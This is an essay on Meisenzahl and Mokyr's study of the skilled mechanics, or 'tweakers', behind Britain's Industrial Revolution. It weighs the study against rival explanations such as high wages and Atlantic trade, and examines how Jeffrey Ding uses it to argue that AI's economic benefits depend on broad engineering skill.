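# The "Tweakers" of the Industrial Revolution and the Argument That AI Adoption Depends on Engineering Skill

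## Who were the "tweakers", and why are they cited in debates about AI?

The "tweakers" were skilled mechanics and engineers who improved, debugged and adapted other people's inventions during Britain's Industrial Revolution. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, argued that Britain led the world in technology partly because it had so many of them, along with skilled workmen who could build the new machines and keep them running. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has since drawn on their study to argue that a country gains more from a technology such as AI by training many people to apply it than by inventing it first.

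Ralf Meisenzahl was an economist at the US Federal Reserve when the study came out. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, later shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on how technology came to drive lasting growth.

The Industrial Revolution, usually dated to the seventy years or so after 1760, brought steam power, mechanical spinning and the factory. Earlier important European inventions, such as the printing press, had barely raised incomes. Now one improvement led to another, and in time economic growth became normal. Mokyr (2021), in *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, asked why this began in Britain, which was not the largest, richest or best-educated country in Europe. Historians have proposed coal, high wages, empire and good political institutions as answers. Mokyr puts most weight on the quality of Britain's best workers.

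### Inventors, tweakers and implementers

The argument starts from a distinction that Mokyr drew in 1990. A macroinvention is a major breakthrough, such as the steam engine, that opens a new line of technology. A microinvention is a small improvement, correction or adaptation of something that already exists. According to *Innovation as economic history*, Nuvolari's (2026) survey of Mokyr's work, Mokyr thought that macroinventions came largely from lucky breakthroughs, which prices and profits could do little to bring about. Microinventions accumulate through steady work, respond to market rewards, and account for much of the gradual rise in productivity.

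Meisenzahl and Mokyr sorted people into three groups along similar lines. Major inventors made the breakthroughs. This group is defined fairly broadly and includes the inventors of the spinning mule and the puddling process for refining iron, which were not dramatic new ideas but had large economic effects. Tweakers fixed flaws in existing inventions, adapted them to new uses and combined them. Implementers built, installed, ran and maintained the new equipment, which took great skill but no originality.

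Tweakers and implementers are hard to tell apart, since anyone who installs a new machine runs into problems its inventor did not foresee. Meisenzahl and Mokyr treated a patent or a prize as a clear sign of creativity. All 759 people in their database had invented or improved something, though most of their work was implementation.

Tweakers and implementers both needed what Meisenzahl and Mokyr call competence: the skill to carry out a design accurately and fill in what its instructions leave out. A competent workman could make parts to fine tolerances, then install, adapt and repair the machine in conditions the blueprint did not cover. Few people had this skill. Meisenzahl and Mokyr looked to the top 3 to 5 percent of the labour force, which included engineers, clockmakers, instrument makers and millwrights, who built and repaired mill machinery. Mokyr later put the figure nearer 2 percent.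 The claim concerns this small group of exceptional workers and has little to do with mass schooling. Many factory hands were still illiterate in 1850, which on this account did Britain little harm.

Inventors needed these workers because an invention that nobody can build well stays a curiosity. Leonardo da Vinci's designs are the usual example, and they appear in both the 2012 study and the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular summary of the laureates' work. Mokyr adds Cornelis Drebbel's submarine and Blaise Pascal's calculator, sound ideas that nobody could scale up.

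The workers needed inventors too. Some historians, among them Maxine Berg and Liliane Hilaire-Pérez, have suggested that artisans could have sustained progress on their own through imitation and gradual improvement. Meisenzahl and Mokyr reply that this process would run into diminishing returns, because each further refinement of the same device yields less until a macroinvention provides something new to refine. They point out that Europe had had sophisticated craftsmen since the late Middle Ages, so if craftsmen were enough, the Industrial Revolution should have started before the later eighteenth century. That is a fair argument that craft skill was not sufficient, but it doesn't settle how much credit inventors and improvers each deserve. In at least one later industry, petroleum refining, the improvers deserve most of it. Meisenzahl and Mokyr cite the economist John Enos, who found in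 1962 that most of that industry's productivity growth came after the original inventions, while people were improving them.

### James Watt's engine

Thomas Newcomen, a Dartmouth blacksmith, had a working steam engine by 1712. In the 1760s the Scottish instrument maker James Watt found a way to make such an engine burn far less fuel, by condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the main cylinder could stay hot. (Watt, the model of the heroic inventor, was improving someone else's machine, which suggests that the line between major inventors and tweakers is also blurry.) Watt's design needed a piston that fitted its cylinder closely enough to stop steam from leaking past.

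Watt struggled to find anyone who could make the parts. In a letter to his partner John Roebuck, which Meisenzahl and Mokyr date to 1765, he complained that "my principal hindrance in erecting engines is always smith-work". According to Grace's Guide, an online reference on British industrial history, one early cylinder was the best its makers could produce, but it was so badly bored that it was scrapped. In a 1769 letter that Grace's Guide reprints, Matthew Boulton, the Birmingham manufacturer who later became Watt's partner, told him that the engine would require money and "very accurate workmanship".

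That same year the engineer John Smeaton built a mill for boring cylinders at the Carron ironworks, with poor results. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster at Bersham in Wales, solved the problem in about 1775. Grace's Guide describes a large rotating bar that ran through the middle of the cylinder and rested in bearings, with a cutting head that slid along the bar as it turned. The bore came out as straight as the bar. Watt could now promise Smeaton a 72-inch cylinder that was off by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence at its worst point. *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for a bar that allegedly came from Wilkinson's works, describes this accuracy as essential to the success of Watt's engine.

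Someone still had to assemble the engines. The Victorian biographer Smiles writes in *Lives of Boulton and Watt* that Watt travelled to Broseley with the parts of an early engine and supervised its assembly himself, because he had no assistant he could trust with the job. The engine was ready in early 1776. Neighbouring ironmasters had put off building Newcomen engines of their own until they could see how Watt's ran.

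A firm cannot sell many engines if the inventor has to attend each one, so Boulton and Watt came to rely on employees such as William Murdoch, a millwright by training who later helped to invent gas lighting. Adam Matthew Publications' *Industrial Revolution*, a guide to Boulton and Watt's papers, lists John Southern as a draughtsman and manager of the firm's Soho Foundry, and James Lawson as an engine erector. Such employees made small changes to engines while building and maintaining them, so they were tweakers as well as implementers.

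Watt's case makes it plausible that a shortage of skill could delay a great invention for years, although he was also short of money. It cannot show that Britain had more skill than France, because the smiths who disappointed Watt were British.

### Tacit knowledge and apprenticeship

Better drawings would not have solved Watt's problem, because much of what a good smith knew was tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising and cannot get from books alone. Machine parts were not yet identical, so workers had to fit each one by hand with files and chisels. Iron-making depended especially heavily on tacit skill. Puddlers, who refined molten iron in a furnace, learned "by doing, not by talking", in the words of a historian whom Meisenzahl and Mokyr quote. In 1752 the French academician Mignot de Montigny wrote that industrial arts never passed between nations in writing and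 that "only the eyes and practice can train men in this work".

Britain had no engineering schools, so young people gained this knowledge as apprentices, working for years under a master who received a fee for training them. Continental countries also had apprentices, but in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), Mokyr argued that Britain's system was better because it was a competitive market. On the Continent, guilds controlled training and prescribed much of its content, while an English boy could look for the master who suited him best. A 1563 English law regulated apprenticeship, but it left out many mechanical trades and people often ignored it.

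The apprenticeship system seems to have responded to demand. Meisenzahl and Mokyr cite the economist Karine van der Beek's work on 1710 to 1772, when England was training more apprentices in machine-building and precision instruments, especially in the industrialising Midlands. The relative fees for highly skilled trades did not rise in the long run, whereas they would have risen if masters had been unable to keep up with demand. The training was also broad enough for workers to change trades. Watt remarked in 1794 that many of his craftsmen had come from related trades, such as millwrighting and surveying. Watchmakers' methods also repeatedly solved problems in textile machinery.

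### Mechanics out, inventions in

The best evidence that Britain was ahead of its neighbours in skill is that its skilled artisans left for the Continent in large numbers, despite a British ban on their emigration that lasted until 1824. Britain was also at war with many of the countries that wanted them for most of the years between 1780 and 1815. John Holker took skilled Lancashire workmen to the young cotton industry in Rouen, and in 1756 became France's inspector-general of foreign manufactures, with orders to recruit more. In a report to the French authorities, he recommended paying the workers' expenses and looking for Catholics. William Wilkinson, the brother of Watt's cylinder-maker, earned 60,000 livres a year for setting up cannon foundries and blast furnaces in France, a salary that Meisenzahl and Mokyr call astronomical.

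After 1815, many more skilled British workers moved to the Continent. French ironworks paid British puddlers substantially more than local ones, which annoyed the local workers, and Englishmen and Scots were still running cotton mills around Vienna in 1840. Almost all industrial spies travelled the other way, from the Continent to Britain.

High wages are better evidence than travellers' compliments, because foreign employers were paying for skills they could not easily find at home. But by 1815 British mechanics had decades of practice in mills and ironworks, and they may have been better only because Britain had industrialised first. Mokyr answers that the recruiting began before the Industrial Revolution, with British textile experts moving to France from about 1714. The Swiss visitor César de Saussure wrote in 1727 that English workmen, "though not inventive", were admirable at improving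 and finishing what the French and Germans had invented. This evidence partly answers the objection, but the early migration was much smaller than the later one, and some of the later demand surely reflected Britain's head start.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr list several continental inventions that were first put to use in Britain, including Robert's paper-making machine, Appert's method of canning food and Koenig's steam-driven printing press. Chlorine bleaching shows how much work it could take to turn an idea into a product. Claude Berthollet invented the process in France, and Boulton and Watt brought it back from a visit in the winter of 1786–87. Scottish chemists then took fourteen years to make it a real commercial success, which they did after Charles Tennant combined the bleaching liquor with lime.

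Mokyr concludes that Britain's comparative advantage, the activity in which its lead was greatest, lay in improving and applying inventions. British inventors also produced about 44 percent of the major inventions of 1750 to 1825, by one count. The inventions brought to Britain from abroad are weaker evidence of British skill than the mechanics who left to work abroad because, as Meisenzahl and Mokyr acknowledge, an inventor might also have chosen Britain for its freer market.

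### General-purpose technologies and diffusion

Meisenzahl and Mokyr remark in a footnote that the idea of the tweaker applies readily to our own time. Applying it to AI requires two more concepts. A general-purpose technology has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users, including how intensively they use it.

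According to a 2024 IMF review of Ding's book, the electrical generator dates to 1871, but American industry did not electrify widely until decades later. Part of the reason was the way factories were set up. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, but kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, gained only modestly. The larger gains came when engineers gave individual machines their own motors and rearranged the floor to suit the work. The engineers had to understand both electricity and the particular factory, and a count of factories with electric power would have missed most of what they did.

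If AI is a general-purpose technology, much of its value will depend on people who can adapt it to particular hospitals, factories and offices. This is why Ding became interested in eighteenth-century mechanics. Mokyr agrees that AI is a general-purpose technology but will not predict its effects. He said in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) that asking for a forecast this early is like asking Newcomen how the steam engine would change the world.

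## What did the study find, and did skill give Britain its lead?

Meisenzahl and Mokyr's data show how Britain's leading mechanics trained and made a living, but they cannot show that Britain had more such people than France or the German states. Later researchers have found better evidence that textile mills within England grew up where mechanics were common, and that engineers became leading inventors in Britain but not in France at the time. Economic historians still disagree about whether skill caused Britain's lead, or whether high wages, cheap coal or overseas trade created the demand for the machines and the people who could build them.

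### The 759 people in the database

Meisenzahl and Mokyr compiled a list of people born between 1660 and 1830 whom the historical literature mentions for their technical ability. They started with biographical dictionaries of engineers and technologists, then worked through histories of particular industries, such as wool, glass and scientific instruments. They checked every entry against the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography, and the patent counts against an 1854 index of British patents.

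People could qualify through a patent or any mention of an improvement to existing technology, but Meisenzahl and Mokyr left out those whose role was purely commercial and most of those known only from a patent. They ended up with 758 men and one woman, Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone. Only 193 of the 759 worked in textiles. The sources are uneven, since the main dictionary is weighted towards builders of roads and canals. It has more than fourteen pages on the civil engineer John Rennie and a page and a half on Henry Maudslay, one of the great toolmakers of the age.

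The study found that 303 of the 759 people in its database had served apprenticeships, which is 40 percent of the total and two-thirds of the 450 whose training is known. About a quarter of the 450 had been to university. The other 309 people, 41 percent of the total, either had no training or left no record of it, and the published table does not separate the two. In principle, the share who had served apprenticeships could be anywhere from 40 to 81 percent. About 80 percent of the textile entries fall into this untrained or unrecorded group, so the two-thirds figure is weak evidence about the most famous industry of the Industrial Revolution. It is more reliable for engineers and instrument makers, whose lives are better documented.

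About 40 percent of people in the database never took out a patent. Patents were expensive and often failed in court, and many engineers disliked them on principle. In textiles only 19 percent went without one, perhaps because rivals could easily copy a machine by taking it apart. Most people in the database relied on their reputations to earn a living. At least 385 were self-employed for their whole careers, and another 82 for part of them. Smeaton, who was in huge demand as a consulting engineer, took out only one patent.

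Meisenzahl and Mokyr also asked whether these mechanics took part in the scientific culture of the time. The economic historian Robert Allen had doubted that this culture reached far beyond a few leading industrialists. Meisenzahl and Mokyr found that 393 of the 759 mechanics, or 52 percent, had published something or joined a learned or technical society. The share in textiles was roughly a tenth. The overall figure could be too low, because small provincial societies left few records, or too high, because publishing or joining a society was one way a minor engineer got into the historical record. Meisenzahl and Mokyr acknowledge both problems, and it is hard to tell which is bigger.

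### Mowery's objections

The economist David Mowery responded in the same volume with *Comment on "The Rate and Direction of Invention"* (2012). His main objection was that the sources record only people who succeeded, and probably only the most successful of those. Because nobody knows how many others tried to improve a machine and failed, the sources can't show whether tweakers succeeded more often in some industries than in others, or whether apprenticeship made them more productive. Mowery also found the line between tweakers and inventors unclear, because Meisenzahl and Mokyr gave no specific criteria and one person could be both over a career. Finally, the study did not compare Britain with another country, which it needed to do to support its claim about Britain's comparative advantage.

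Meisenzahl and Mokyr admit to a "tip-of-the-iceberg" problem, because most competent technicians left too little evidence for historians to find them. They respond that skill and success vary continuously, so if the moderately successful resemble the famous, the people below them may not be so different either. To test this, they compared the full database with 72 people in it who appear in two of Mokyr's earlier books, including Watt, Smeaton and the cotton-spinning pioneer Richard Arkwright.

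| | All 759 | The 72 famous inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Served an apprenticeship | 40% | 54% |
| No training, or none recorded | 41% | 18% |
| Never took out a patent | 40% | 19% |
| Took out more than ten patents | 5% | 21% |
| Owned a business | 62% | 79% |
| Published or joined a society | 52% | 63% |

Meisenzahl and Mokyr have a point about training. Among people whose training was recorded, about two-thirds of each group had served apprenticeships, so the difference in the table's first row mostly reflects better records for the famous. The groups are much less alike on patents. Even a close match would only show that the very famous resembled the fairly well known. The argument concerns tens of thousands of workmen who appear in no dictionary, and a fitter who built excellent engines but never improved one could not have entered the database.

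A bigger problem is that the study doesn't compare Britain with other countries. Meisenzahl and Mokyr's case for a British lead rests on the fact that foreigners recruited British mechanics, and their database adds little support.

### Mechanics and mills in 41 counties

If skilled mechanics mattered, mechanised industry should have developed where they were already plentiful. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) tested this in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* by comparing the 41 counties of England. They measured industrialisation mainly by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831.

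Skill was harder to measure, because there was no census before 1801. Kelly and colleagues used the 1851 census to count the mechanics and toolmakers aged sixty and over who had been born in each county. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s, so their numbers are a rough measure of each county's skill at that time. The three economists compared this measure with factors including farm wages in the 1760s, access to markets, distance from coal, water power, literacy (the share of convicts who could read) and the number of banks.

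Skill, low wages and access to markets accounted for about 70 percent of the variation between counties in the share of men working in textiles. Coal, water power, literacy and banks explained almost none of the rest. The estimates imply that, other things equal, a county with twice as many mechanics had about four times the share of men in textiles, while a county with wages 10 percent higher had a share about 44 percent smaller. Both estimates are imprecise. A 1 percent difference in skill goes with a difference of about 2 percent in textile employment, but anything from roughly 1 to 3 percent would fit the data. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) reached the same broad conclusions in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

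Gloucestershire and West Yorkshire show the pattern. Gloucestershire dominated the English woollen industry in the middle of the eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics and failed to mechanise. By 1851 it was a minor producer, and the factories of West Yorkshire dominated the trade.

Kelly and colleagues use trade between regions to explain why skill built up in places with low wages. As transport improved, counties with poor soil could buy food from elsewhere and specialise in manufacturing. Some made nails or cheap cloth, which took little skill. But the areas around Birmingham, Sheffield and Liverpool made tools, steel and watches, and their craftsmen could later turn to making machinery.

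As a check, the economists looked at shoemaking, garment-making, woodworking and food processing, which had barely mechanised. Skill made no difference there, as the theory predicts. It also made no measurable difference in the metal industries, which is harder to explain. Those industries clustered near coal and in three West Midland counties that had worked metal for centuries. Kelly and colleagues argue that this clustering reflects older skills in forging and smelting. That is plausible, but their measure of mechanical skill does not capture those older skills, so the statistical evidence that mechanics mattered comes only from textiles.

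With only 41 counties, more than one explanation can fit the data. An earlier paper by the same three economists (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *In which English counties was the Industrial Revolution most strongly rooted?*, 2015) also found that industry grew in low-wage areas and that energy mattered little. But it identified a large number of small farms as one of the main features of the successful counties.

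Another difficulty is that mills were already spreading by the 1790s, so they may have created the demand for mechanics. Kelly and colleagues tried to get around this with a technique called instrumental variables. They used only the part of the variation in skill that could be predicted from the fees watchmakers charged their apprentices between 1750 and 1780. Competition should have kept these fees down where there were many skilled masters. The estimated effect of skill came out about 50 percent larger, though less precise.

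*The Last Crusade*, a Progress Forum essay largely sympathetic to the study, doubts that the fees solve the problem. If trade or early textile growth had already drawn masters to a county by 1760, it would have lowered the fees there too. The essay also questions why the estimate rose, since removing the influence of mills on skill should have reduced it. Both objections are good. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), which Mokyr co-wrote, makes a case similar to the study's using an earlier measure, the number of apprentices who trained with wrights in each district between 1710 and 1750, before the cotton mills could have attracted them.

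There is also direct evidence that machines increased skill. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf found that counties with more steam engines in 1800 had a larger share of skilled workers. To show that the engines were the cause, they used the location of coal-bearing rock, which made engines cheaper to run in some counties. Kelly and colleagues also found more mechanics near coal, but they argue that coal gave metalworkers cheap heat, and that generations of practice with furnaces and forges made them skilled. Both explanations predict skilled workers near coalfields, and both may be true. If so, coal had more to do with the growth of textiles than the county results suggest, because it helped produce the mechanics.

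### The rise of the engineer

*The Rise of the Engineer* (2022), by the Northwestern University economist W. Walker Hanlon, came closer to the international comparison that Mowery had asked for. Hanlon sorted British patents by the occupation each inventor gave. Engineers were almost absent before 1760, but they accounted for about 10 percent of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 percent by the 1840s and just under 30 percent by the 1860s.

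This could have been a change of label, with the same sort of people adopting a more impressive title. But engineers produced more patents per decade than other inventors, and their patents were of higher quality by several measures and covered a wider range of technologies. Hanlon also followed individuals over time, and found that people became more productive and worked with more co-inventors once they started to call themselves engineers. (Some of them may have adopted the title because their careers were already taking off.)

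Before 1750, most people in charge of major civil engineering projects had little training or experience in such work. Afterwards, the job increasingly went to the heads of established firms, who trained the next generation.

In France, Hanlon found no similar rise in patents between 1791 and 1843. Manufacturers continued to dominate French invention. The engineers who patented in France were more productive than other inventors there, as in Britain, and many of them were of British origin.

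This is the best quantitative evidence that Britain had something France lacked. But it concerns people who designed and invented, so it supports the claim about tweakers better than the claim about implementers. In 1818 Henry Palmer told the first meeting of what became the Institution of Civil Engineers that an engineer was "a mediator between the Philosopher and the working Mechanic". Patent records contain little information about the working mechanic. The rise of engineers also happened alongside the Industrial Revolution, which limits what it can explain. Hanlon mainly offers it as a reason why growth continued, since people who specialised in invention got better at it.

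### High wages and cheap coal

Robert Allen's 2009 book offers a rival explanation based on costs. Labour in Britain was expensive compared with coal and machinery, so a machine that replaced workers with fuel and equipment could make money there but lose it where labour was cheap and fuel was expensive. Only British inventors therefore had a reason to spend years on such machines. Other countries adopted the machines once British engineers had improved them enough to be worth using even where wages were low.

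*What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the point with an emperor who turns down the gift of a steam engine. He has plenty of slaves and doesn't want to burn scarce fuel to save their labour. He also complains that his best craftsmen would need years to assemble the engine. Better mechanics would have solved that problem, but he still would not have wanted it.

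The theory also offers an answer to why simple inventions did not appear earlier, a question that is awkward for Mokyr. As pseudoerasmus (2016) notes in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, many of the early inventions were not very difficult. A competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, the hand-powered machine that began the mechanisation of cotton spinning. If so, a shortage of skill can hardly explain why nobody had built one before.

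Allen can also explain why British inventions had larger effects than French ones. In a passage Mowery quotes, he argues that cheap iron and the steam engine made general mechanisation possible, while French advances in paper, glass and knitting did not. Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger (2022), in *Why Britain?*, similarly found from British and French patents that British inventors worked in technologies more central to the network through which inventions influence one another. That fits Allen's account, though it doesn't show that wages led the inventors to those technologies.

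*The Last Crusade* cites work by Judy Stephenson, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf which suggests that Allen's wage estimates were mistaken. Even if British wages were higher, employers did not necessarily pay more to get a job done, because British workers were better fed and more productive. Kelly and colleagues argue that English labour was no more expensive than French labour once productivity is taken into account, and that highly skilled labour was considerably cheaper.

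The county study adds to these doubts. The mills went to the low-wage north, whereas the high-wage south should have mechanised first if high wages had driven mechanisation. Wages in the industrialising counties overtook those in the south only after the mills came, rising by 80 to 90 percent between the 1760s and the 1830s, before adjusting for inflation. Most early mills also did not need coal for power. As late as 1800, water supplied about 70 percent of Britain's industrial power and coal about 20 percent.

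Mokyr and his colleagues also deny that the machines were simple. The jenny was simple, but Samuel Crompton's spinning mule took at least six years of experiment. Insurers divided a mill's equipment into "millwright's work", which supplied the power, and "clockmaker's work", which was the machinery. At one textile mill in 1799 they valued the clockmaker's work at £950 and the millwright's work at £350.

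Allen's side has a strong reply to the county evidence, which is that every English county may have had expensive labour and cheap coal by continental standards. In that case, wages and coal could explain why the Industrial Revolution happened in England, and skill could explain why it happened in Lancashire and not in Gloucestershire. *The Last Crusade* prefers the skill explanation but concedes that a comparison within England cannot refute Allen. Settling the matter would require comparing wages, fuel prices and skills across countries, and so far researchers have studied wages far more than skills.

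The critics' evidence about inventors' motives is also weaker than it looks. According to one count that Mokyr has used, only 3.7 percent of British patentees said they were trying to save labour. But whatever the inventor intended, a mill owner deciding whether to buy a machine would work out what it would save.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr allow that wages may have steered inventors towards saving labour, but deny that wages can explain why there was so much invention. People in the eighteenth century wanted better medicine and farming as well as cheaper cloth, but productivity rose far more in textiles and iron. They infer that progress depended on what engineers and workmen could do. This seems reasonable, and Allen's wage explanation could still be right for some of the machines.

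### Atlantic trade

Other historians accept that skill was important and ask what created it. Berg and Hudson, in *Slavery, Atlantic trade and skills*, argue that Britain's dominance of Atlantic trade, including the slave trade and the Caribbean plantations, was the major cause of its lead. This trade created fast-growing markets for textiles and metal goods, and the industries that made them employed many of the skilled workers. Zahedieh, in *Britain's Atlantic slave economy, the market for knowledge and skills*, similarly argues that the slave economy transformed the market for skills, and that Mokyr has paid too little attention to demand.

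The flexibility of English apprenticeship supports both sides. *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution*, another paper Mokyr co-wrote, attributes England's high level of skill to this flexibility. If masters took on more apprentices whenever industry needed them, much of Britain's skill was a response to growing markets, as Berg and Hudson would expect. But a country whose guilds restricted training would have gained fewer mechanics from the same growth in trade.

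## How does Jeffrey Ding get from British mechanics to AI?

Ding treats Britain's mechanics as an early example of a general pattern, in which the country that trains enough people to use a general-purpose technology throughout its economy gains the most from it. He thinks the United States later had this advantage over Germany and Japan, and in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he judged the country better placed than China to have it again with AI. The tweaker study supports Ding on the value of skill, but it credits a small elite who mostly trained as apprentices, while Ding stresses a broad base of engineers and the institutions that produce them.

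### From a new technology to a national lead

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) asked how technological revolutions change which country has the leading economy. The standard answer, the leading-sector account, is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits until its rivals catch up. Ding proposed that countries rise through a slower process.

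Ding's argument begins with general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he argued that one country can hardly corner all the innovations in a technology this basic. Several countries will therefore have access to it, and how widely their firms use it will set them apart.

This takes decades, because engineers have to fit the technology to each industry separately, as they did when American factories electrified. A country needs far more people to do this than to invent the technology. Ding calls the education, training and professional bodies that supply these people "skill infrastructure". These bodies also carry information between the people who make the technology and the people who apply it. A machine-builder needs to know what keeps breaking in a customer's mill, and the mill's engineer needs to know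 what the newest machines can do.

The last step in the argument is that wide use of a technology can give a country a productivity lead. Suppose a new industry makes up 5 percent of the economy and its productivity grows by 8 percent a year. That adds 0.4 percentage points to national productivity growth. A technology that raises productivity by only 1 percent a year in industries making up 80 percent of the economy adds 0.8 points, twice as much. On the leading-sector account, however, the new industry will grow and pull others along with it. If wide use gives a country even a modest advantage for decades, that country can overtake the leader.

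The two accounts differ on four points that historians can check.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's diffusion account |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | After decades of gradual adoption |
| Where the winner is ahead | Inventing and selling the new products | Using the technology |
| Where productivity grows | Mainly in a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
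| Which institutions matter | Those that support top inventors and research | Those that train many engineers |

### Iron, cotton and the tweakers

Ding puts less weight on cotton textiles, the obvious leading sector of the Industrial Revolution, than on iron, which had uses in many industries, and on the mechanics who could make things from it. He argues that Britain's surge came late and owed more to the spread of iron than to profits from cotton.

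Meisenzahl and Mokyr support Ding on timing. They note that industries with advancing technology grew quickly but were small in 1760, so at first they had little effect on overall economic growth. They also stress how many industries improved, including brewing, glass, paper and shipbuilding. And they come close to Ding's theory when they argue that a nation with high technical competence could use major inventions no matter where they were made.

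Ding uses the tweaker study as evidence that Britain's advantage lay in its mechanics. Its figures on publishing and membership of learned or technical societies are especially useful to him because they suggest in which industries people shared their knowledge. The table below counts everyone who published, joined a society or did both. Some totals include halves because Meisenzahl and Mokyr counted a person who worked in two fields as one half in each.

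| Field | People | Published or joined a society | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, railways and canals | 89.5 | 63.5 | 71% |
| Other engineering | 148 | 111 | 75% |
| Instruments | 90.5 | 67 | 74% |
| Iron and metals | 51 | 22 | 43% |
| *These four fields together* | 379 | 263.5 | 70% |
| Textiles | 193 | 16.5 | 9% |

Ding would expect the gap between 70 percent and 9 percent if mechanical knowledge spread between industries and textile knowledge mostly stayed within textiles. Two people in the database show the contrast. The instrument maker Edward Troughton kept secret for years one of his methods for dividing a scale, but then wrote a description that was read to the Royal Society and won him a medal. Titus Salt, who worked out how to make cloth from alpaca wool, never patented or published his processes, and became the richest man in Bradford.

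The iron and metal workers are a problem for Ding's argument. Iron is central to his account of Britain, but only 22 of the 51 workers in that field had published or joined a society. That share is well above the one for textiles but well below the 74 percent for the other three fields combined.

The sources probably exaggerate the gap too, because publishing or joining a society helped people get into the database, and textile workers left much thinner records. Meisenzahl and Mokyr could not establish how 62 percent of the textile workers made a living, so they may well have missed some society memberships. Better records could narrow the gap, but it is so large that I would be surprised if they closed it.

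The county study by Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda is also awkward for Ding, because it linked mechanics to growth in textiles, which he regards as the leading sector, but not in the metal industries. Ding could fairly reply that his theory concerns the use of iron machinery, and that a mechanized cotton mill is a good example. On that reading, the study supports his theory, but cotton and iron become much harder to separate as rival explanations.

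### A small elite or a broad base?

Meisenzahl and Mokyr credit the top 3 to 5 percent of the workforce and suggest that a few thousand people may have played a crucial role. In his thesis, Ding looks instead at how Britain widened its pool of skilled mechanics, and at the skills needed for what he calls "diffused average technology". These claims are different because a country could have superb engineers at the top and too few ordinary ones, or the reverse.

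Meisenzahl and Mokyr also differ from Ding on where the skill came from. They give most of the credit to apprenticeship, while he stresses institutions. Many of the British institutions that taught mechanics date from the 1820s or later. The London Mechanics' Institute, which offered working men lectures and a library, opened in 1823.

That was too late for most of the tweakers. Of the 759 people in the database, 533 were born before 1800. An apprentice usually finished at about 21, so nearly all of them would have completed their training before the institute opened. Training didn't change much for the 226 people born later. Among those whose education is known, 66 percent of the earlier group and 70 percent of the later one had served apprenticeships, while the share who had been to university fell slightly. These figures could miss apprentices who also went to evening lectures, so the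 new institutions may have helped some of them, but there is no sign here that the institutions produced Britain's best mechanics.

Ding compares countries, while Meisenzahl and Mokyr describe British progress as mainly local, with each industry relying on talent from its own area. They think the patent office and bodies such as the Royal Society still gave it some unity.

The two readings are easier to reconcile because Ding uses "broad" to contrast a large body of engineers with a handful of brilliant inventors. He isn't claiming that the whole population needs to understand the technology. Meisenzahl and Mokyr also reject the focus on superstars, and recommend studying the group between the superstars and the average worker. Their top few percent of the workforce came to tens of thousands of mechanics.

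It is also plausible that the elite designed and debugged the machines before 1820, and that a larger number of ordinary mechanics then spread them through the economy. This sequence would fit Ding's view that Britain's surge came late, but the tweaker study can't confirm it because its database doesn't include the ordinary mechanics.

The remaining disagreement matters for policy. A government should concentrate on excellent training for the best few percent if they mattered most, but open more training places if the number of competent engineers mattered most. Meisenzahl and Mokyr call the policy implications of their work "far from obvious", and add only that education policy would have to take account of how small the crucial group was. Ding is much more confident, and the basis for that has to come mainly from his later cases.

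### American machine tools and Japanese computers

In the late nineteenth century, both the United States and Germany were overtaking Britain. Germany was strong in chemicals, one of the most science-based industries of the time. Ding argues that the United States did better because it spread the use of machine tools, which cut metal parts so accurately that any part would fit any copy of the product. Manufacturers could use these tools to make guns, sewing machines and bicycles. The tools required large numbers of average mechanical engineers, and Ding argues that American institutions were better at producing them.

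Japan, the cautionary case, was a leader in semiconductors and consumer electronics by the 1980s, and many American commentators expected it to overtake the United States. Its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, Ding's explanation is that the United States had a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists, so it could bring computers into more kinds of work.

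Japan's stagnation had other causes, including the collapse of a huge property and share bubble. But Ding has good evidence that computing was part of the problem. Japanese productivity grew about as fast as American productivity in the industries that produced information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it intensively. A general slump would not obviously produce that pattern. It could still reflect something other than a shortage of engineers, such as weak competition in Japanese retailing and services, which would have given firms less reason to reorganise around computers.

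### The United States and China

Ding thinks AI is a general-purpose technology and electric vehicles are not. His reason is that advances in AI are changing the electric-vehicle industry, for example by predicting when parts need maintenance, while advances in electric vehicles are not changing AI. He therefore sees excitement about China's lead in electric vehicles as an example of the leading-sector mistake. He doesn't expect the cars to transform China's long-run growth, though they may matter a great deal for transport and the climate.

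Ding was originally sceptical about China. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023) separated a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations. He argued that, judged on the second, China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". For AI, he looked at how many training institutions met a baseline of quality, instead of comparing the best laboratories. He found more such institutions in the United States than in China, according to *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, an interview published by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

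This measure suits the theory because it counts places that can train a competent engineer, whether or not they have a famous one. It is still indirect, because graduates move between countries, people learn on the job, and a count of institutions leaves out how many students each one teaches.

Ding also pointed to China's lower use of technologies such as industrial robots. By 2023, however, China had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 295 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

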